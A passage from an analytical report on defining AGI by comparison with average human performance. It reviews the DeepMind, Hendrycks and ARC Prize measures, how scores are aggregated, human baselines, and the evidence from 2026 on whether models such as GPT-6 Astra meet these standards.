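From level 2 upward, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. The median skilled adult performs about as well as the median adult when nearly everyone has the skill, but much better when the skill is rare. Most adults can't program, for example, so a system that writes one simple working program outperforms the median adult, though it may be worse than almost every programmer.

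Nobody is skilled at everything. A system that matched the median programmer, the median accountant and the median speaker of each of fifty languages would be Competent at all of those tasks, but no human could match it. Taken literally, the 2023 definition of "Competent" is therefore much more demanding than the median human, and anyone who claims that a system has reached Competent AGI needs to specify whether they mean the literal definition or the median human.

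DeepMind has since proposed a third group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want to sample widely but also to know how a system will do in real situations, which often require knowledge people learn in school.

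In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues base their AGI score on a "well-educated adult", which they say does not mean a college graduate. A score of 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the test covers. Many graduates would score lower because they have forgotten material such as calculus.

Census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) show roughly how many people each group leaves out. In 2022, 9 percent of Americans aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma, and 37 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. In the extreme case where everyone without a diploma would score lower than everyone with one, the median of DeepMind's sample would be at about the 55th percentile of American adults, only slightly above the median for all adults. By the same reasoning, the median of a sample containing only people with bachelor's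 degrees could be as high as the 82nd percentile. Requiring a diploma would matter more in a country where fewer people finish school.

### The tasks

Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks because they think a body makes a system more general but isn't essential. They require *metacognitive* abilities, such as learning a new skill or recognizing when to ask for help. They also want tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to grade than a multiple-choice quiz. Since nobody could list every task, they imagine a benchmark that testers keep adding to. They don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 percent, because individual people also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent.

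That paper does not include a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues go further and divide cognition into ten *faculties*, drawing on psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in and processing sights, sounds and text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech or actions, such as mouse movements.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
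- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas.

The other two, *problem solving* and *social cognition*, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

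Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The developer must not have seen the questions, because a system trained on the answers would show only that it remembers them. The human sample then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperformed on each faculty. The ten percentages make up its *cognitive profile*.

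A score below the median on even one faculty indicates a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues also ask for error margins, because the same model can give very different answers when it repeats a complex task.

The protocol was still a plan when it was published in March 2026, and the accompanying profiles described hypothetical systems. Good tests existed for problem solving and world knowledge, but there were large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the best tests were public.

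Creativity is not one of the ten abilities. Psychologists commonly call a product creative if it is both novel and of high quality, but Burnell and colleagues point out that quality is subjective and depends on the field, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. Novelty and quality may also just be features of intelligent behavior in general. So they test some components of creativity instead: flexible thinking under executive functions, world knowledge under memory, and problem solving. This is reasonable for the average-human standard, but a perfect profile would not show that a system can make discoveries, since someone can have all these components and never produce a new result.

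Hendrycks and colleagues also use ten abilities, but a different ten, drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists built this model of human intelligence from a century of test results, and it underlies most modern IQ tests. Speed is one of the ten abilities, whereas DeepMind recommends measuring it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. In their AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues treat reading and writing as one ability and mathematics as another. They don't treat attention or metacognition as separate abilities, and they spread social skills over several of the ten.

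The AGI score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, such as asking whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or asking for the name of a person the system met yesterday. Anyone can test a system with the best questions available and grade the answers. Companies can't easily train a model for such a test, but two graders may reach different scores. Burnell and colleagues also criticize existing measures of AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues set the 100 percent mark by judging what a well-educated adult can do, without testing a large sample of such adults.

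### Combining the scores

Each ability contributes up to 10 points to the AGI score, and the total is the sum.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
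| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. It could not recall the next day what a user had told it, or retain a procedure it had just learned. It also got no points for adaptation, a small part of on-the-spot reasoning. Adaptation is typically tested with a card-sorting game in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

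Adding up the scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind doesn't work this way, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storing what one has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, and they warn that a system that scored 90 percent overall but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. They weight the ten scores equally to emphasize breadth. They provide the total for convenience and recommend reporting all ten scores with it.

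Fourati's solution is a different kind of average. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the *generalized mean* with exponent *p* is

M(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit there is the *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, and as *p* goes toward minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

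If one system scores 60 and 40 and another scores 100 and 0, both have an ordinary average of 50. The first has a geometric mean of about 49, the square root of 2,400, while the second has a geometric mean of zero. Calculating a geometric mean involves multiplying the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero even if the system has nine other perfect scores.

No value of *p* is obviously the right one, so Fourati averages M(*p*) over all values from −1 to 1, which amounts to measuring the area under the curve. GPT-5 gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58, from an earlier version of the AGI score.)

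Any zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5, although the true value is zero. Using a billionth would have given 8 percent. The choice matters much less for his final measure, which would be about 22 percent with a true zero.

The 24 percent score is so low almost entirely because of one entry in the table, the 0 for long-term memory storage. When Fourati raises that entry to 30 percent and leaves everything else alone, the ordinary average rises by 3 points, to 61, while his own measure more than doubles, to about 55. It's hard to believe that this change would take a model from a quarter of the way to AGI to more than half, though users would notice if it began to remember things.

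The result also depends on how the list divides mental abilities. DeepMind treats memory as one faculty. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and averaged GPT-5's scores for storage and retrieval, the geometric mean of the resulting nine scores would have been 55 percent instead of zero. The ordinary average would have risen only from 58 to 62 percent.

Fourati counts it in his favor that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The Pro version solved about 18 percent of them. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason why the share of hard puzzles a model can solve should equal its progress toward AGI. On an easier set, the result would have been close to the ordinary average instead.

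Single scores work better for people because people's abilities are correlated. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations, not to how many abilities someone has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. Someone with an excellent vocabulary is probably above average at reasoning too.

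When Krakauer analyzed the benchmark scores of 19 language models in the same way, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Much of that may simply be because newer models are better at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when companies began to build models specialized for reasoning. The later group has only four models, so the fall is only suggestive. The benchmarks also test skills that language models were built for. None of them would have revealed that GPT-5 can't form a memory, which is why the full profile is more informative than any average of it.

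### How many people are average at everything

One possible requirement is that a system be at least average on each of DeepMind's ten faculties. The following calculation, which is this report's own, estimates how many people would meet that requirement.

By definition, half of people are above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, the share above the median on all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Because human abilities are positively correlated, the true share must be larger. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, one factor would account for 55 percent of the variation, which is within the range Krakauer gives for people.

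A person's score on faculty *i* can be modelled as *Z*ᵢ − *Z*₀, where *Z*₀ to *Z*₁₀ are eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve. Each score has a median of zero. Any two scores share the term *Z*₀, which contributes half the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5 as required. The person is above the median on all ten faculties exactly when *Z*₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the share of people above the median on all ten is exactly 1 in 11.

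About 91 percent of people would therefore fail a test that requires them to be above average at everything. *Z*₀ is just as likely to be second smallest, third smallest and so on, so a person picked at random is equally likely to beat the median on any number of faculties from zero to ten, and the typical person beats it on five.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty taken separately. But by the same calculation, only 1 person in 11 is below the median on every faculty, so ten people in eleven would still outperform, on at least one faculty, a system that was just above every median. The system would, however, be more consistent across faculties than most people.

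### Whether AGI should include most people

The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions like Hassabis's, which require an AI to do anything that any human can do, because nearly all people would fail them. It proposes "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that reasons at a human level but may lack long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

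One commenter on the essay reverses its title, arguing that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter says that nearly everything interesting humanity does is the work of people who can do what most people can't. Writers had for years used "AGI" to mean machines powerful enough to be dangerous, so readers will think of those machines when they see the term.

The commenter is right that an average person's abilities are not what makes AI dangerous or scientifically important. This is a reason to have a research standard as well, but it doesn't justify excluding average humans from the average-human standard. The calculation above strengthens the essay's objection, because a rule based only on the median excludes ten people in eleven.

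A lower minimum would fix this. A rule could require a system to reach the 10th percentile on every faculty and the median on at least five. With the same assumptions as before, about 60 percent of people would meet the first requirement, and most would meet the second. GPT-5 would fail because of its memory. Both the 10th percentile and the median are arbitrary choices.

The stricter rule still has some merit. People choose work that suits them and ask friends for help with the rest, so they can mostly avoid what they are bad at. But millions of people use the same AI model for every kind of task, and together they will run into each of its weaknesses every day. A system above the median on all ten faculties would be a better general assistant than one as uneven as a person. Its developers could fairly advertise that, but the system would be much more consistent than a typical human.

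Another commenter suggests comparing AI with the median person after a month of training in the task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, yet anyone would expect an AGI to play a decent game. This comparison handles rare skills better than either of DeepMind's groups, because the untrained median adult is too easy to beat at chess or programming, and the median skilled adult may have practiced for decades. But it would be expensive to train hundreds of people for a month in each skill.

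### Whether "human-level" means anything definite

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they have, and no agreed set of tasks exists for comparing them. Even a representative person would not be general in any formal sense, since people fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. He calls the phrase a "sociological comparison". In his view, a claim about AGI has no definite meaning without a specified set of tasks, how often each kind comes up, a measure of performance, and limits on time, computing power and tools.

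He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. For example, suppose an AGI must succeed at 90 percent of tasks, and a system succeeds at 91 percent. If the testers replace 2 percent of the tasks, all of which the system can do, with tasks it can't do, the same system drops to 89 percent and is no longer an AGI.

Comparing a model with people can still be useful, and a sociological comparison can be precise. For example, someone can check the claim that a model is "above the median of 1,000 American adults with high-school diplomas, on these tasks, in 2026." Majumdar's argument is an objection to calling a model "human-level" without giving these details.

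A statement about average human performance should include a date because that performance changes. Genewein and colleagues call it a moving target, since better education and technology make people more capable. They therefore specify today's humans for AGI. For superintelligence, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, partly so that the experts can't win by building a superintelligence themselves. Morris and colleagues think that whether people in a baseline should have tools, including AI tools, depends on the task. For example, it makes sense to judge a self-driving car's safety against a driver who has modern safety features, because the car would replace that driver.

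Testing conditions can change whether AI models outperform people, even when the people and questions stay the same. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people on 960 questions about images. Sometimes people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and got the question afterward. Other times they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing gets 50 percent, people were right 67 percent of the time after a glimpse and 81 percent with unlimited time. Of 20 AI models, 13 did better than people who had only a glimpse, but only 6 did better than people who read the question first and had unlimited time.

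Few testers would call an 80-millisecond glimpse a fair baseline. Less obvious test conditions also affect human scores. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 99 percent, but the participants in this study scored only 61 percent even with unlimited time. They could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens. Someone who used the lower figure would conclude that a model scoring 80 percent was superhuman.

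Readers usually can't check this. Kang and colleagues found that 52 of 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this kind had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that claims of superhuman performance at understanding language were not adequately grounded. Its recommendations include better pay and training for the people in the baseline, to match the effort that developers put into improving their systems. Bored participants earning a few cents per question have little reason to try. Their scores are seriously flawed as a measure of average human ability because they understate what the median person can do.

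### The model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a model together with its harness. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. A score for the bare model would also be a poor measure of the product people use. They add that the human brain is also modular.

They admit that, as a result, the same model appears more intelligent in a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues say the people in the baseline should at least have the same tools.

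Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such help. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a model's strengths to cover up a weakness. A model that can't store memories can reread a very long transcript every time it answers, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. They think these workarounds create an illusion of general ability, which may lead people to misjudge how close AGI is.

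If a developer gives GPT-5 a notebook file for writing down what users tell it, and the next day it recalls the name of someone it met, DeepMind's approach would count that as remembering, because the framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. Hendrycks and colleagues could call the notebook a contortion. But people also keep notebooks, and doctors aren't considered less capable because they check patients' charts.

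A harder test could settle part of this disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that long transcripts will fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience, because rereading takes a lot of computation and the model loses track of what matters. A tester could give the system a month of work in which each day's tasks depend on what happened earlier, and give the same work to people with notebooks. If the system does as well as the median person, its memory meets the average-human standard, however that memory is implemented. The result would apply only to that model in that harness, since the same model in a plain chat window might still retain nothing from one day to the next.

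## Whether current models match the average person

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." Like Brockman, who had welcomed reporters to the AGI era, he gave no definition or test. The most systematic reply was *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject. The society collected the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since 1950 and compared them with Astra's published results.

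There were many results on recent benchmarks of reasoning, programming, web browsing and professional work. For two of the best-known older tests, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. These were Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a program to originate something its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

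A new model may be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than the model it replaced on banking support and on reasoning over long documents, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. The result is strong evidence of OpenAI's abilities, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof. The same caution applies to the average-human standard, which concerns a single system. If a company has one model that beats most people at reading charts and another that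 beats them at arithmetic, it still may not have a model that does both.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman cited for the AGI era, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. A player, human or AI, can try the available actions but has to work out what they do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation chose this format because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on both how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player needs. A system scores 100 percent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed that level.

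ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7 percent with effort set to "none" when the software preserved its state.

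Many news stories compared the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, is still very large.

The higher score is arguably the better one to compare with people's scores, because a person doesn't lose her train of thought after every move, while a model in the standard harness loses whatever it didn't write down. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

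The human results make this dispute less important than it looks. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played at a testing center in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes and a single attempt at each game. The foundation describes the benchmark as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. But a typical person doesn't finish most of the games. The foundation's published counts for 25 games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. In 15 of those games, fewer than half of the players finished.

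OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48 percent on those 25 games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate fits the completion counts. Astra's 62.7 percent comes from a different set of games, so the comparison is rough, but Astra probably did better than the average tester whichever harness it used. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games even with its reasoning preserved, which is below the estimated average for testers.

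Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, when its reasoning was preserved. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so it is stricter than the median of all who tried.

Newer models have scored higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with its reasoning preserved. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3 percent, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads with 81.2 percent.

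The best models therefore meet the average-human standard on this kind of task. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it gives good reasons. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is messier and more open-ended. A system that works out a puzzle in one sitting may still be unable to learn a job over several months. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. That would move the series toward the research standard, so a low score on the new version would not show that a model is worse than an ordinary person.

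### Questions that people find easy

Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at." *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), looks for failures of this kind with 544 questions that need no expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

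Each of the 136 question families has an original question and three variants that change the names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they used for screening got it wrong at least once. They then tested 18 models without tools, asking each one every question six times.

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues think this kind of figure leaves out what users most need to know, so they separate a model's *ceiling* from its *floor*. They have each model attempt each of the four questions in a family four times. The ceiling is the share of families in which at least one of the 16 answers is right, and the floor is the share in which all 16 are right. The five best models all had a ceiling of 100 percent, but their floors averaged 86 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra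 had the highest floor, at 92 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 74 percent. The weakest of the 18 models had a ceiling of 99 percent and a floor of 19 percent.

A ceiling near 100 percent shows that a model has some grasp of every kind of task in the exam, but a model with a low floor is unreliable. The ceiling matters more for work that people check, such as proofs, and the floor matters more for routine jobs, such as reading invoices.

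Small error rates add up quickly over 16 answers. If a model were right 98 percent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right in only about 72 percent of families (0.98¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 97.8 percent on a single try, does much better than that because its errors are not random. It gets at least one of four attempts right on 97.9 percent of questions and all four right on 97.5 percent, so it nearly always misses the same few questions. Other models are less consistent, and across all 18 models about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right.

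Four people answered the original question in each family, once each, with pen and paper. On the questions that made it into the exam, they were right 90.8 percent of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try, although the exam was meant to expose the models' weaknesses. The selection of questions also favored people, because Kelly and colleagues threw out any family if fewer than three of the four people had solved its original question.

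Nobody has measured how consistent people are on these questions, so the 86 percent doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. A person who was right 90.8 percent of the time, with errors that fell at random, would answer all four questions in a family correctly only 68 percent of the time and would give 16 correct answers in a row about 21 percent of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who understands a question tends to keep getting it right.

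The evidence is much stronger that models and people make different mistakes. People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones, while the reverse was true of the models. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Several people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, or left out a letter when copying the capital letters from a sentence.

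More computation does little to improve the models' performance on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its floor fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Walsh's prediction is therefore probably safe, at least for questions about pictures. This weakness is a failure by any definition that requires a system to do everything an ordinary person can, but a few such weaknesses need not matter if the definition requires only *most* cognitive tasks.

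### Computer use and office work

Brockman gave most weight to Astra's ability to use a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6 percent of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, but there doesn't seem to be a human baseline for that version. People completed about 72 percent of the tasks in the original OSWorld of 2024. Because the two scores come from different versions of the test, they don't show whether Astra uses a computer as well as people do.

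Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran a more realistic test. It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly and judged the results by the standards it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. When one of Epoch's researchers tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed all of the tasks.

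*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including those two, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

These results are good evidence that the models are not drop-in replacements for skilled staff, but weak evidence about whether they match the average person, because the comparison group is people whom a research institute chose to hire. A typical adult who had to draft a research article for Epoch might well score below 65 percent, though nobody has checked. The results are more relevant to Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level, which compares models with skilled adults, and to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

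OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026). Such a result might have helped to test the charter's definition.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, reaches a more favorable verdict. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. In his experience, the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. His definition requires far more skill than the average-human standard but covers a narrower range of tasks, since it leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. He notes that it excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

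### Memory and learning from experience

GPT-5 got an AGI score of 57 percent in 2025, with no points for storing new memories. No AGI score appears to have been published for any later model, and no one seems to have completed one of the cognitive profiles that DeepMind proposed in March 2026. The two most careful attempts to define average human performance therefore provide no results for Astra or Fable 5.2.

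The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, listed what the models of early 2026 did worse than almost all humans. They couldn't manage anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. They couldn't learn from experience over more than about a week, because that was roughly as much as they could consider at once. They were easy to cheat when they ran a vending machine, and they couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. Todd expected newer models in a good harness to get a higher AGI score than GPT-5, especially for memory, but doubted they would reach 100 percent on every ability.

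Parts of this list are probably out of date. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. Slay the Spire is much shorter than Pokémon, but this improvement suggests that a failure at one game in early 2026 is a poor guide to how models perform by the end of the year.

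Memory is harder to judge. A harness can preserve a model's reasoning through a game of ARC-AGI-3, but only for that game. Neither this nor a notebook file shows whether a model can get better at a job over weeks, as a new employee does, without being told what will matter later. On the available evidence, long-term learning is the largest gap in the case that current models meet the average-human standard, both because models fall short at it and because it hasn't been tested enough.

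### Physical tasks

Whether physical tasks count depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues leave them out, as does any definition limited to cognitive tasks. MIRI's old example, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, is a physical task, and so is much of the economically valuable work mentioned in OpenAI's charter.

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten household and light industrial tasks, giving them control of a simulated humanoid robot with a head camera and two three-fingered hands (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task ten times in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

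The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus, or fit a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a destination. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

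Results from a real robot are similar. The robotics company XDOF has language models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time two months later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

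Neither result has a human baseline. Almost any adult can put a plate in a dishwasher, but would find it much harder to do so by writing commands for a robot's 29 joints, so it's unclear how much of the failure is due to the model and how much to the robot. Either way, no current system does the physical tasks of an ordinary household as well as an ordinary person, so none meets a definition of AGI that includes those tasks.

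### For and against calling it AGI

People who say that AGI has arrived are mostly referring to the breadth of what models can do. Agüera y Arcas made that case in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, arguing that the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that predicting the next word requires a system to learn so much about the world that mastering language makes everything else possible. In people, language is separate enough from other abilities that brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak or understand words while leaving her able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models have no such clean separation.

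The visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are evidence against the stronger claim, that mastering language lets a model do everything else. If that were true, a model that can write a legal brief should also be able to count the keys on a ring. The weaker claim, that these systems can attempt almost anything, has been true for years.

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the more demanding case that existing models already have general intelligence at the human level. They also denied that AGI requires revolutionary discoveries, and they are right about that if AGI refers to what ordinary people can do. Their argument is a reason to drop Hassabis's Einstein Test as a requirement, but not to drop memory or perception. Typical people remember what they learned last week, and when the comment appeared there was little evidence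 that any model could do so reliably.

Huang's post is worth much less as evidence. He gave no grounds for it, and NVIDIA is a major partner of OpenAI.

Ben Goertzel objects that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. This is an odd objection by the average-human standard, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be far above the typical person. When he adds that it lacks a creative spark, he is asking for something closer to the research standard.

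Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power on a simple question. His view resembles Bennett's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and current models do badly by that definition. But efficiency in training is separate from performance, and a model that needs far more training than a person can still perform as well on a task.

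Melanie Mitchell doubts that exams are a good enough way to measure how machines think, and believes nobody has one yet, according to a summary of her views in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She considers AI a kind of "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals, because these psychologists have long had to watch for subjects who get the right answer for the wrong reason. In the early 1900s, for example, a horse seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

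Kelly and colleagues similarly found that in about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the detail they had changed, or had accepted a false premise. A person who passes a reasoning test can usually handle a slightly different one, so testers need only a small sample of questions. To test a model they need many variants, and most of the benchmarks behind the AGI claims have none.

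The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the model's release. He called Astra impressive but said the key question was how robust its abilities are. He expected it to have plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch's results fit that prediction fairly well.

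### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

When Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus accused him of offering "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. Marcus pointed to ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

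Four of the tasks are more or less within an ordinary person's reach: following the plot of a new film, following the plot of a new novel, writing a short biography without making things up, and learning the basics of a new video game within hours. Three require professional skill: writing a sound legal brief, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three call for a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, each produced with little or no human help.

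Three of the ten tasks are prize-worthy, so a system has to do at least one of them to reach eight. A typical adult would manage about four of the ten, and a very good lawyer perhaps five. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had already helped to develop a different definition, which the AGI score uses. The complaint is fair by the average-human standard, because a system that failed the bet could still be better than nearly everyone at nearly everything.

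The list also has the opposite problem. A model could pass eight tasks without being able to follow a film, and the total alone would not show whether it had made a great discovery or written a good screenplay. The bet is a reasonable way to settle an argument between two people, but its total mixes the average-human standard with the research standard, so it doesn't clearly show whether a model meets either one.

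### Which definitions current models meet

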